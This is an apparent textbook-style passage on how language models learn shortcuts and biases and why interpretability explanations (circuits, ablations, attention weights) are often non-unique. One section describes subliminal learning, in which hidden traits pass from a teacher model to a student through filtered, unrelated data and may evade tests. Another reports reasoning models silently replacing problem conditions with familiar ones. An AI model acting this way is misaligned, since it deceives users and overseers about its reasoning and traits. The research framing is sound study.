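Rare words don't always impair a model's decisions. White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, measured how often models preferred a grammatical sentence to an almost identical ungrammatical one, such as "Victoria finds this book" to "Victoria finds these book". They generated 67,000 pairs with common nouns, verbs and adjectives, and another 67,000 with very rare ones. The seven models they compared assigned lower probabilities to sentences with rarer words, but their share of correct preferences fell by only 0.6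 to 2.6 percentage points. A rare word lowers the probability of both sentences in a pair, so much of its effect cancels in the difference between their log probabilities.

Performance fell more when the right choice depended on knowing facts about a particular word, such as whether a verb has a passive form. It was stable or improved when a visible ending carried the information, as in agreement between "this" and a singular noun. The models had evidently learned some grammatical rules that extend to words that were rare in their training data. An effect of word frequency on the probability a model assigns to a text is therefore weak evidence that frequency also affects the model's decisions.

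### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't the reason the answer is right. The classic example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models had learned to answer "yes" whenever the second sentence used only words from the first. In MNLI, a standard training set, 2,158 examples supported this rule and 261 contradicted it, so it was right in 89 percent of the cases where it applied.

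"Right for the Wrong Reasons" introduced HANS, a test set in which three simple rules for judging whether one sentence follows from another fail half of the time. One rule is that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, but "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, and three other networks scored well on MNLI, a standard dataset for the same task. On the HANS examples where the rules fail, most of their scores were below 10 percent, while guessing would give 50. When the subject and object were swapped, BERT got every example wrong.

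The errors came partly from the training data, since adding examples like those in HANS reduced them. Priors also mattered. One of the four networks was given a grammatical tree for each sentence, and on some tests it did better than two networks trained on the same data without trees. So MNLI contained some evidence against the shortcuts, and a structural prior helped a model use it. But BERT, which also had no trees, beat the tree-based network on other tests.

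Researchers have found similar shortcuts in more recent, far larger models. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo-2 models on facts from Wikipedia, using a different sentence structure for each type of fact. They then swapped the structures, so that a fact about a country, for example, appeared in the form used for genres. Accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.51 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.94 to 0.40 for the 13-billion-parameter model. When the researchers kept the usual structure but replaced key words with their opposites, both models still gave the original answer at least 90 percent of the time.

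In Shaib and colleagues' experiment, the link between structure and subject was perfect, unlike in ordinary text. The experiment shows that models will use such a cue when it is available, but not how often they do so after normal training. The researchers also found signs of the same pattern in models already in use, including GPT-4o, when they tested them with instructions from an existing training collection.

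In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested a shortcut that models had learned from the Internet. They collected 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which is three days after Friday, so no trick is needed.

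Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each question ten times. On average, they answered 84.9 percent of the real riddles correctly, but only 50.7 percent of the altered ones. The 100 human participants answered 50.5 percent of the real riddles and 80.5 percent of the altered ones correctly. In about nine out of ten errors on altered riddles, the models invented a trick that wasn't needed.

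Fascendini and colleagues also tested for memorization by giving each model the first 40 percent of a riddle and asking for the rest. If a model could recite a riddle almost word for word, it was more likely to solve that riddle and less likely to solve the altered version. This is good evidence that the training text both helped and misled the models, though it is only a correlation. None of the models used an extended reasoning mode, so the figures may overstate the problem for models that reason before answering. The models also differed widely, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost much less accuracy than the others.

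### Judgements triggered by dialect

Models can learn social biases in the same way, and dialect can trigger them even without an explicit word such as "nurse". *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann et al., 2024) tested this by giving language models text in African American English or Standard American English and asking for judgements about the speaker, without mentioning race. In part of the study, the paired texts had the same meaning, so only the dialect could account for a difference. The models associated speakers of African American English with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs, and convicted them more often in hypothetical trials.

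A model can learn to associate dialect with guilt even if no training document states the link. Dialect helps predict the next word, so a model that predicts text well must recognise dialects. If texts in or about a dialect also tend to describe people in certain ways, training on next-word prediction rewards the model for linking the two. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment varies the prompt, not the training data. It therefore shows that dialect influences the model's judgement, but not which texts taught the association.

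### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In all of these cases, someone who knew what to count could find the regularity in the training text. Cloud and colleagues discovered an exception in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes how a "teacher" model instructed to love owls generated sequences of numbers. The researchers filtered out anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned (further trained) a "student" model on the rest. The student also developed a preference for owls. The effect also occurred when the teacher generated computer code or written reasoning.

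The trait passes mainly when teacher and student start from the same learned weights. Blank and colleagues explain this by a single direction in the residual stream. The instruction adds roughly the same vector to the teacher's activations whatever the prompt is about. This vector makes the teacher favour an animal and slightly changes which numbers it produces. A student with the same weights can imitate those numbers by learning a similar vector, and so it acquires the preference too. In another model, the vector for the same animal affects numbers differently, so imitating the teacher's numbers doesn't lead the student to learn it.

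Their interventions support this account. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it generated the numbers, the students acquired almost none of the preference. Undoing the change along the corresponding direction in a trained student removed more than half of the preference.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that subliminal learning is fragile in models whose weights are public. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation than updating all the weights. It leaves the original weight matrices fixed and adds to each a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. Their shared inner dimension, the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be. In one test, the student mentioned wolves in 9 percent of its answers about animals before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it did so in 1 percent at rank 2, 50 percent at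 rank 32 and 22 percent at rank 256. The rank 32 figure fell to 13 percent when Nief and colleagues removed the general instruction that had preceded every training example ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud..."). Fine-tuning all the weights produced no subliminal learning.

The word "artifact" may be too strong, because Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public. Newer studies have extended the finding to other settings. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained students only on the students' own outputs, which the teacher scored, and the students still acquired a hidden trait of the teacher. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports transfer between different kinds of data. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student may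 instead acquire a trait related to the teacher's, which a test for the original trait alone would miss.

These results limit what anyone can explain by reading training data. A person could read all 10,000 number sequences in such a dataset and find nothing about owls, even though the sequences caused the student's preference for them. Comparing training runs with and without the sequences would reveal their influence. The same sequences affect a different model differently, so the explanation has to include the student's starting weights as well as its data. So far, the evidence concerns fine-tuning on the output of a closely related model, not training from scratch on text written by people.

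### What post-training changes

In post-training, which follows next-token training, developers of assistants fine-tune the model on good answers and then use reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they receive high scores from people, other models or automatic checks. Maximising reward has a different effect from minimising cross-entropy. Suppose raters prefer "she" in 80 percent of cases, each preferred answer earns one point, and the model writes "she" with probability q. The expected reward is 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q, which is highest at q = 1. Maximising reward alone would therefore make the model choose the majority preference every time, even when software samples from its probabilities.

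To prevent such extremes, developers often add a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. For a single choice between two pronouns, the best solution is then

D_after = D_before + (r_she − r_he)/β

where r is the average reward for each pronoun. If D starts at 1.39, the rewards are 0.8 and 0.2, and β is 0.5, then D rises to 2.59 and "she" gets 93 percent. If the raters have no preference, D stays at 1.39. Real training doesn't reach this ideal solution, and it also changes associations that nobody scored. Still, the formula shows why a bias from the first stage can survive: where the rewards don't favour either answer, nothing pushes D away from its old value.

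The experiments fit this picture fairly well. Rewards for correct reasoning greatly improved o1's results on rare tasks, but it still did better when the correct answer was a likely one. Instruction tuning didn't stop the OLMo-2 models from relying on sentence structure. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes reasoning models, including o3, that replaced the conditions of altered problems with familiar ones. In a version of the Fibonacci rabbit puzzle, one model changed "permanently infertile" rabbits into "temporarily infertile" ones and solved the well-known problem. Hofmann and colleagues found that training on human feedback improved what models said about Black people when asked directly, but the prejudice against the dialect remained, and tests that used only direct questions would have missed it.

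### Knowledge or bias?

Many regularities that a model learns are useful. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) makes this point about models that process both pictures and text. Knowing that chickens have two legs helps with almost every photograph of a chicken, but it misleads a model that has to count the legs in a picture edited to show a different number. One can defend models' errors on altered riddles in a similar way, because nearly every text that looks like a riddle contains a trick, so it is reasonable to infer from experience that the next one will too. Fascendini and colleagues answer that it makes no difference what we call this expectation, because either way the models fail to check whether the question requires a trick.

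Rational inference combines prior expectations with the evidence at hand, and decisive evidence should overrule even strong expectations. A model that gives "she" odds of 4 to 1 after "The nurse said that" is using the only information it has. If the text has already called the nurse "he", the model should favor "he" instead. One way to test for bias is therefore to change the input so that it clearly determines an answer that goes against the usual pattern, and check whether the model's answer changes. GPT-4 failed this test on ciphers, even though the letters completely determined the answer.

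The test doesn't cover cases in which the input leaves the answer open. Separating knowledge from bias in these cases requires a standard to compare the model with, which could be the training text, the world or an ideal such as equal treatment. It also requires a decision about which information may influence the answer. For example, a court should not infer guilt from a defendant's dialect, however well the two might correlate in some set of records. Giving "she" a probability of 80 percent after "nurse" may be exactly right for a program that restores missing words in old novels, but it would be a fault in one that drafts references for job applicants.

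## Why can many different computations give the same behaviour?

Suppose two developers train the same small transformer from different random starting weights, and both models give "she" a probability of 80 percent after "The nurse said that". The models may compute this number in different ways, so a correct explanation of one could be wrong for the other.

Suppose two researchers study one of these models. One finds a circuit of ten attention heads that reproduces the preference, and the other finds ten different heads that reproduce it equally well. More training runs won't settle their disagreement, because the evidence about this one model fits both circuits. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence singles out one value for it, and interpretability researchers have borrowed the term for explanations.

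### Balanced brackets

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied how much trained models can differ on a task with a well-known solution. The models learned to continue sequences of properly nested brackets, where "[()]" is allowed but "([)]" is not. A programmer would normally solve this with a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top of a pile and removing it when the matching closing bracket arrives. After "([]", only "(" is left on the pile, so the only closing bracket that can follow is ")". A transformer that worked this way would give most of its attention to the last unmatched opening bracket, and earlier researchers had reported such patterns in trained models.

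Wen and colleagues proved that the task requires much less. Their proof covers a two-layer transformer whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket, where depth means the number of brackets open at that point. Let o and c be the first-layer vectors of an opening bracket and its partner, and let q and q′ be the vectors of any two closing brackets at which the model makes a prediction. The balance condition is

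(o − c)ᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q (q − q′) = 0

where W_K and W_Q are the matrices that produce keys and queries. In words, the gap between the attention scores of two partners is the same for every query. Softmax turns a constant gap into a constant ratio of weights, which allows the partners to cancel. If an opening bracket always gets twice the weight of its partner, for instance, the partner can have the value vector −2v where the opening bracket has v. With weights of 2w and w, the pair then adds 2w·v − w·2v = 0 to the head's output.

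Matching pairs have to cancel because they don't affect which bracket must close next. If each pair left a small remainder, the remainders from a long run of pairs would add up and obscure the one unmatched bracket that matters. Wen and colleagues show that this condition is necessary for optimal prediction at every length, provided that every bracket contributes something to the head's output. It is also sufficient if the vectors are suitable and the MLP is large enough.

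The condition does not specify which brackets should get large weights. Uniform attention satisfies it, since all the scores are equal and every gap is zero. After "([]" the model has four tokens, including a starting token that precedes the text, and each gets a weight of 0.25. The two square brackets have opposite values and cancel. That leaves a quarter of the starting token's value plus a quarter of the value of "(", from which the MLP can determine that a round bracket is still open. Values also differ by depth, so when several brackets are open, the MLP can determine which one is innermost. The attention weights in this solution contain no information about nesting, because only the value vectors and the MLP are used to track it.

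### What training produced

Wen and colleagues then trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets, with two types of bracket nested at most four deep. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97 percent accuracy, but most didn't have stack-like attention. Models whose attention was fixed to be uniform were more than 99 percent accurate.

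The attention patterns also varied between training runs that differed only in their random starting weights. The attention matrices from 40 runs were compared in pairs on one sequence by summing the squared differences between their entries. The average sum was 2.20 with position encodings and 2.27 without. For purely random attention patterns it was 2.85, so the trained models differed from one another more than three-quarters as much as random patterns do.

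Fixing the first layer so that it passed on only type and depth reduced the average to 0.24, which supports the idea that weak structural priors allow varied solutions. But the patterns of these constrained models still changed with the learning rate and with how the vectors encoded type and depth, and most were still not stack-like.

Inspecting a single weight matrix is also unreliable. Wen and colleagues prove that a large enough transformer with random weights can almost certainly be turned into a close approximation of any given smaller transformer by setting the right weights to zero. Two networks can therefore be identical in whichever single matrix a researcher inspects and still compute different functions.

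These results concern methods that examine one part of a network in isolation, which Wen and colleagues call myopic. They say that their findings don't contradict research on whole circuits, and their experiments support this. The balance condition depends on how keys, queries and values work together, and it predicted behaviour that the attention patterns did not. Models that violated it less were more accurate on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length, and adding a training term that reduced the violations improved accuracy further.

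### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) analysed whole networks that had learned to add two numbers modulo 59. They found two algorithms, both of which arrange the numbers evenly around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. The clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers a and b, which involves multiplying their coordinates, and gives each candidate answer c the logit

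cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w = 2πk/p, where p is the number of points on the circle and k is a whole number that sets their order. The logit reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. Their midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre that depends only on the sum. The MLP identifies this line with absolute values, which are easy to build from neurons that set negative numbers to zero. The logit becomes

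|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. On a 12-hour clock, 0 + 1 and 10 + 3 both equal 1, and the clock algorithm gives that answer a logit of 1 both times. The pizza algorithm gives it 0.97 for 0 + 1 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, because 10 and 3 are almost opposite each other. For 1 + 7 the midpoint is the centre, so every answer gets a logit of zero. Networks compensate by combining several circles with different values of k. In one pizza network, the most important circle alone gave 32.8 percent accuracy, and the top three together gave 91.4 percent.

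An ordinary one-layer transformer learned the clock algorithm, and a version with constant attention weights learned the pizza algorithm. Both reached perfect accuracy. When Zhong and colleagues mixed the two kinds of attention, the learned algorithm changed fairly abruptly from pizza to clock as the share of ordinary attention rose, and in wider networks it changed at a higher share. So the architecture influences which algorithm training finds but doesn't completely determine it, since some networks seemed to combine the two and many used neither. Only 34 percent of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6 to 12 percent of the deeper ones did.

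Whole-network analysis distinguished the two algorithms. In a pizza network reduced to a single circle, the pizza formula accounted for 99 percent of the variation in the logits and the clock formula for 75 percent. The embeddings alone would not have shown the difference, because they form a circle in both cases. But this comparison relied on having a precise formula for each algorithm, and the researchers had none for the networks without circles.

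### Many explanations of one small network

Telling two networks apart is easier than showing that a network has only one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for them to test very large numbers of candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

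The researchers first tried every way of deleting neurons and connections, and found 85 sub-networks, or circuits, that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched each neuron's activations. Each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, from an algorithm to its location in the network. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and these have different intermediate steps. To test whether a network implements an algorithm, a researcher assigns each intermediate step to a group of neurons. An interchange intervention then replaces those neurons' activations with the ones they have for another input, and makes the same change in the algorithm. The algorithm passes if its output always matches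 the network's. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms on the same network and both passed perfectly, with 159 ways to match them to neurons.

The totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because a circuit with one superfluous neuron counts as a separate circuit. But the two algorithms are different, and both passed a strict causal test. The median number of interpretations also grew with network size, rising from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers went from two neurons to five. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer interpretations, so a demanding task may reduce the number, though no network in the main comparison of sizes had exactly one.

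All of these were plain feed-forward networks with no attention, so this kind of ambiguity is not unique to transformers. Méloux and colleagues also ask whether it matters. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Similarly, someone who only wants to predict or control a network could accept any explanation that works. The comparison is less reassuring when explanations agree only on tested inputs, because they may make different predictions about new ones.

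### Redundancy and self-repair

A network can also have several explanations because it computes the same thing in two places. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. The input is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A researcher who sets B to zero still gets the right output for both inputs, and might conclude that A is the circuit. Setting A to zero instead gives equally good evidence for B. A preference for small circuits can't decide between them, because each has one node.

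A different intervention resolves the ambiguity. When the input is 0, forcing A to 1 changes the output to 1, which could not happen if only B mattered. Forcing B to 1 also changes the output to 1, which rules out A alone, so the only remaining explanation includes both nodes.

In this example both copies are always active, whereas backup heads take over only when another head fails. In 2022 Wang and colleagues found such heads in GPT-2 using a test called indirect object identification, in which a model has to complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. McGrath and colleagues described similar compensation in 2023 and called it the hydra effect.

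### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, argue that the ambiguity goes beyond backup heads. They represented GPT-2 as a graph in which each connection carries one component's output to another. They used an optimiser to search for a small set of connections that could complete the name task with all the others set to zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections from the first solution.

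The two resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each less than 4 percent of the total, and both ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. They shared only 96 connections. The pairs of circuits for eight other tasks overlapped by only 5 to 11 percent, and all were more than 90 percent accurate. Across 20 searches on the name task, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one solution, but only 11 appeared in every solution.

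Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the same task are active side by side in the normal model, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that several circuits can perform the task in isolation. Removing the first circuit from GPT-2 reduced accuracy to 46 percent, about the level of guessing, even though 93 percent of the second circuit remained. If the second circuit worked independently, one might expect it to keep the model working. The optimiser used to find the circuits may also partly create them. Wen and colleagues proved that deleting the right weights can turn even a random network into a useful one, so the success of a heavily pruned model doesn't establish that the full model works the same way.

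The degree of ambiguity also depended on the standard for success. With another search method, circuits that only had to choose the right name overlapped by as little as 6 percent. When they also had to match GPT-2's probabilities for all other words, the smallest overlap was 34 percent, so the stricter standard reduced the ambiguity considerably but did not remove it.

The 11 shared connections may be a common core, since they reached over 90 percent accuracy alone. Chen and colleagues reduced them to a chain of three, which runs from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output, and still got 86.7 percent. Deleting any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 percent or more, but deleting any two reduced it to about 31 percent, so these three are clearly more important than most connections. They must also contribute by routes other than this chain,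 because otherwise deleting one would do as much damage as deleting two.

### Different circuits, same mechanism

Two circuits may look different and still carry out the same mechanism at a coarser level, much as two programs can run the same algorithm with different variables. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a copying task in five Pythia models, a family of language models with public training data. After a sequence such as A B C D, some other words, and then A B C again, the model should produce D. They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training data and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They extracted three circuits per condition from each model, 75 in total.

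Circuits from different word-frequency bands had different connections, and those for rare words were larger, but these differences don't show that the models process rare and common words differently. Connections found in only one band also helped with words from the others. In the four larger models, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Internal activations from different bands were also interchangeable when swapped. Repeated searches within a single band produced different circuits too, so much of the variety came from the search itself.

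A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. In six of these models, ablations had already confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the same analysis detected the difference. This makes the result for copying fairly strong, although the analysis could still have missed very small effects, or differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

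The study also found that a common way of scoring circuits hides such differences. Many researchers keep all the outgoing connections of every component in a circuit, even those the search rejected. Doing so raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) makes a similar argument about the clock and the pizza, reporting that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders when divided by several other numbers. In one pizza network, a group of neurons supports answers about four apart. Other groups support answers with other spacings, and only the correct sum gets support from all of them. Clock networks show the same pattern.

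This common description is useful, but it can't be used to predict which individual sums a damaged or noisy pizza network will get wrong. It leaves out that the pizza algorithm, unlike the clock algorithm, has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. A description of the pizza algorithm itself can also leave out detail. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong and colleagues checked what the pizza network's MLP computes by listing its outputs for all inputs, which doesn't show how the MLP computes them. Whether two networks "do the same thing" therefore depends on which of their behaviours someone wants to explain.

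### How many neurons does it take?

To demonstrate interpretability, researchers often change a small group of neurons and show that the model's answer changes. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined how much of such a group is necessary. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" (Scar). Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. The model then gave the intermediate answer, "Simba". Across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, such patching made the intermediate answer more likely than the correct one in 28 of 32 questions, while patching random groups of 12 neurons never did.

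A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. In one model, four neurons were enough to change the answer to the Lion King question, while the other two models needed seven and eight. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer.

Two separate sets of neurons can each be enough to change the model's answer even if the model doesn't contain two separate mechanisms. The neurons' effects roughly added up, and addition alone can produce this result. Suppose the correct answer leads by 1.8 in logits and each of the 12 neurons can reduce the lead by 0.5. Any four neurons are then enough to erase the lead, so the 12 can be split into three separate sets that each do so. If the lead is 4.8, it takes ten neurons, and any two sets of ten must overlap. Yavuz's results are consistent with this explanation. Separate sets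 existed in 13 of 15 cases with a lead below 4, but in only 4 of 13 with a larger lead. He chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so this comparison is exploratory.

The selected neurons had similar effects when Yavuz rephrased a question, but much weaker effects on other questions. They were evidently connected to that question, although part of their effect came from disrupting the correct answer rather than from supplying a new one.

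### Zero ablation and resampling

In another experiment, Yavuz showed that the choice of ablation method can determine whether neurons seem to matter at all. A 600-million-parameter model answered questions about capitals by choosing between two cities, such as Paris and Stockholm. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The effects of the selected neurons also added up neatly and carried over to new questions, so by the usual standards they looked like a circuit for capitals.

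Resampling, which replaces the activations with those from a different question, changed almost nothing because the activations hardly varied between questions. Their typical size was 2.53, but they typically differed by only 0.12 from their average over other questions, so zero ablation changed them far more than resampling did.

The two results are compatible because the methods test different things. Zero ablation tests whether the model depends on the neurons having roughly their usual values, while resampling tests whether it depends on what varies between inputs. Resampling is more relevant to explaining why the model chose Paris over Stockholm, since a nearly constant signal can't indicate which city is right. Zero ablation is relevant to what the model needs to work at all, but it can also push activations outside their normal range and cause damage that has little to do with the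 task.

The choice of what to replace activations with also affects which circuits researchers find. Using the same search method and threshold, Chen and colleagues found circuits averaging 353 connections when they replaced activations with those from another input, and 2,195 when they used zeros. A claim that a circuit is small or complete is hard to assess without knowing which method produced it.

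### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found active regions in its brain because they had deliberately not corrected for making thousands of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has a similar problem. Researchers have used input attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods to get plausible explanations from networks with random weights. These explanations can't describe learned mechanisms, because the networks haven't learned anything.

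The proposed remedy begins with a comparison. A researcher applies the same method to the trained model and to B copies with random weights, then calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 random copies, the smallest possible p is about 0.01. Twenty are enough to get below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The paper applies this test to probes on BERT. Probes trained to tell positive from negative film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer, but no layer did significantly better than the random copies. Probes for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, passed the test only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already present in the words and random layers pass it on. The comparison with random copies isolates the contribution of training, which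 a comparison with guessing exaggerates.

The test can also support a claim. In Pythia-160M, a probe could partly predict a place's location from the embedding of its name alone. Random layers weakened this information and trained layers slightly strengthened it, so by the last layers the probe was clearly more accurate on the trained model than on the one with random layers.

Beyond this test, the paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the model an explanation must answer, which forms it may take and how to measure its errors. The best explanation e is the one with the lowest average error:

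L(e) = average over questions of error(model's answer, e's answer)

The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest error. If several tie, adding questions can rule some out, as forcing A or B to 1 did in the two-node example. Researchers would also report how much their result changes with different data, random seeds and methods.

According to the paper, researchers who believe that each network runs one true algorithm, and who aim to find it, need identifiability the most, because without it they couldn't know that they had found it. The paper accepts the more practical objection that nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate algorithms in a large model.

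Comparison with random networks doesn't solve that problem. In a trained network with two redundant pathways, either pathway could easily beat every random copy, and a researcher who found only one would have no reason to look for the other. The paper recommends reporting all the candidates until an experiment distinguishes between them, here by stating that "either pathway suffices".

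## Do attention weights show which inputs decided the output?

Attention weights look like a ready-made explanation of a model's output. Software can display each head's weights as a heat map, with darker colours for larger weights. If "nurse" has a weight of 0.71 when a model produces "she", many people would conclude that "nurse" was the main reason for that output.

Most of the bracket models that Wen and colleagues studied predicted brackets accurately without the attention pattern that a stack would produce, which gives some reason to doubt that attention weights show which inputs decided the output. But an attention heat map is only supposed to show which words influenced one output, which is less than explaining a whole algorithm. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether it does show this.

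### Jain and Wallace's two tests

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions, with a single attention layer on top. Later papers about transformers often omit this detail when they cite the result. The BiLSTM computes a vector hₜ for each word t, the attention layer gives that word a weight αₜ, and the network makes its prediction from the weighted average Σ αₜhₜ. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles, recognising diagnoses in hospital records and answering questions about a text.

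Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. If different weights lead to the same prediction, those weights are as good an explanation as the originals.

"Attention is not Explanation" compared the attention weights with each word's gradient (calculated with the attention held fixed) and with the effect of leaving the word out. Kendall's τ measured the agreement; it is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On most of the classification tasks, the average τ between attention and gradients was between 0.35 and 0.47. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.4 means that the two rankings put 70 percent of all pairs of words in the same order, compared with 50 percent by chance. The average was only about 0.1 for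 telling hockey posts from baseball posts, and 0.2 for questions about CNN articles.

For a simpler network that processed each word separately before averaging, τ was around 0.7 on most tasks. Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM caused the difference. Its vector at "waste" can contain information from every other word in the review, so a large weight at that position doesn't mean "waste" itself was important.

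"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether different attention weights change the prediction. The first experiment shuffled the weights at random and kept everything else in the trained network fixed. The prediction often barely changed, even when the original weights had been concentrated on a few words. The second searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones while changing the output probabilities by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the adversarial ones emphasised "was", but the network gave the review a score of 0.01 with both.

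In some cases, the attention weights did affect the output. When the network recognised diabetes in a hospital record, changing the weights usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words in the record made the diagnosis clear. Jain and Wallace also acknowledged that gradients are not a ground truth, and that a prediction may have several plausible explanations.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

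Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the adversarial weights. A trained network computes its attention weights using parameters learned together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Their search was also loosely constrained, since an average IMDb film review in their data has 179 tokens, which gives 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve.

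Wiegreffe and Pinter also rejected the idea that an explanation has to be the only one. They argued that attention could provide one of several explanations, especially for someone who wants a plausible account rather than a faithful one. This argument doesn't help a reader who wants to know what the network actually used, and they accepted that it is reasonable to require a single explanation in that case.

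Their own tests used six of the classification tasks, again with LSTMs. They first fixed all the attention weights to be equal and measured the change in F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases a network finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. Equal weights barely changed the score on the two news tasks. On articles about business and world affairs, for example, it fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They dropped these two tasks because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes task, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

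Next they trained the same network from eight different random starting points to see how much the attention weights normally vary. The weights were fairly stable for short film reviews. For records of patients without diabetes, they already varied a lot between ordinary training runs, so it is less surprising that an adversary could change them too.

They then trained a whole network to make the same predictions as the original while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. This adversary computes its weights for every text with one set of parameters, so the objection to choosing them by hand doesn't apply. It was still quite successful. The difference is measured from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights with no overlap. On IMDb reviews, one adversary reached an average difference of 0.615 with an F1 of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original network. On the diabetes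 task, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.690 at a similar difference.

Finally, they gave the weights to a much simpler network that sees each word in isolation, and measured how well it could do the task with them. F1 scores were as follows:

| Task | Equal weights | Weights the simple network learned | Weights from the original LSTM | Weights from the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
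| Type of anaemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short film reviews | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb reviews | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights were more useful than those the simple network learned itself, so the LSTM's weights contain information about which words matter for the task. The adversary's weights were much less useful, except on anaemia.

This is good evidence that trained attention isn't arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the weights explain the LSTM's own predictions. The adversary classified film reviews as well as the original did, even though its weights were nearly useless to a network that sees one word at a time. The most likely reason is that its vectors at unimportant words contained information from important ones, the problem Jain and Wallace had described. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves concluded that their results should make people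 cautious about looking for the one true explanation in attention weights.

### From one attention layer to many

The networks in this debate had one attention layer, which fed directly into the prediction. A transformer the size of ViT-Base has 144 attention heads. Each head produces its own heat map for every input, and most heads influence the output only through later layers.

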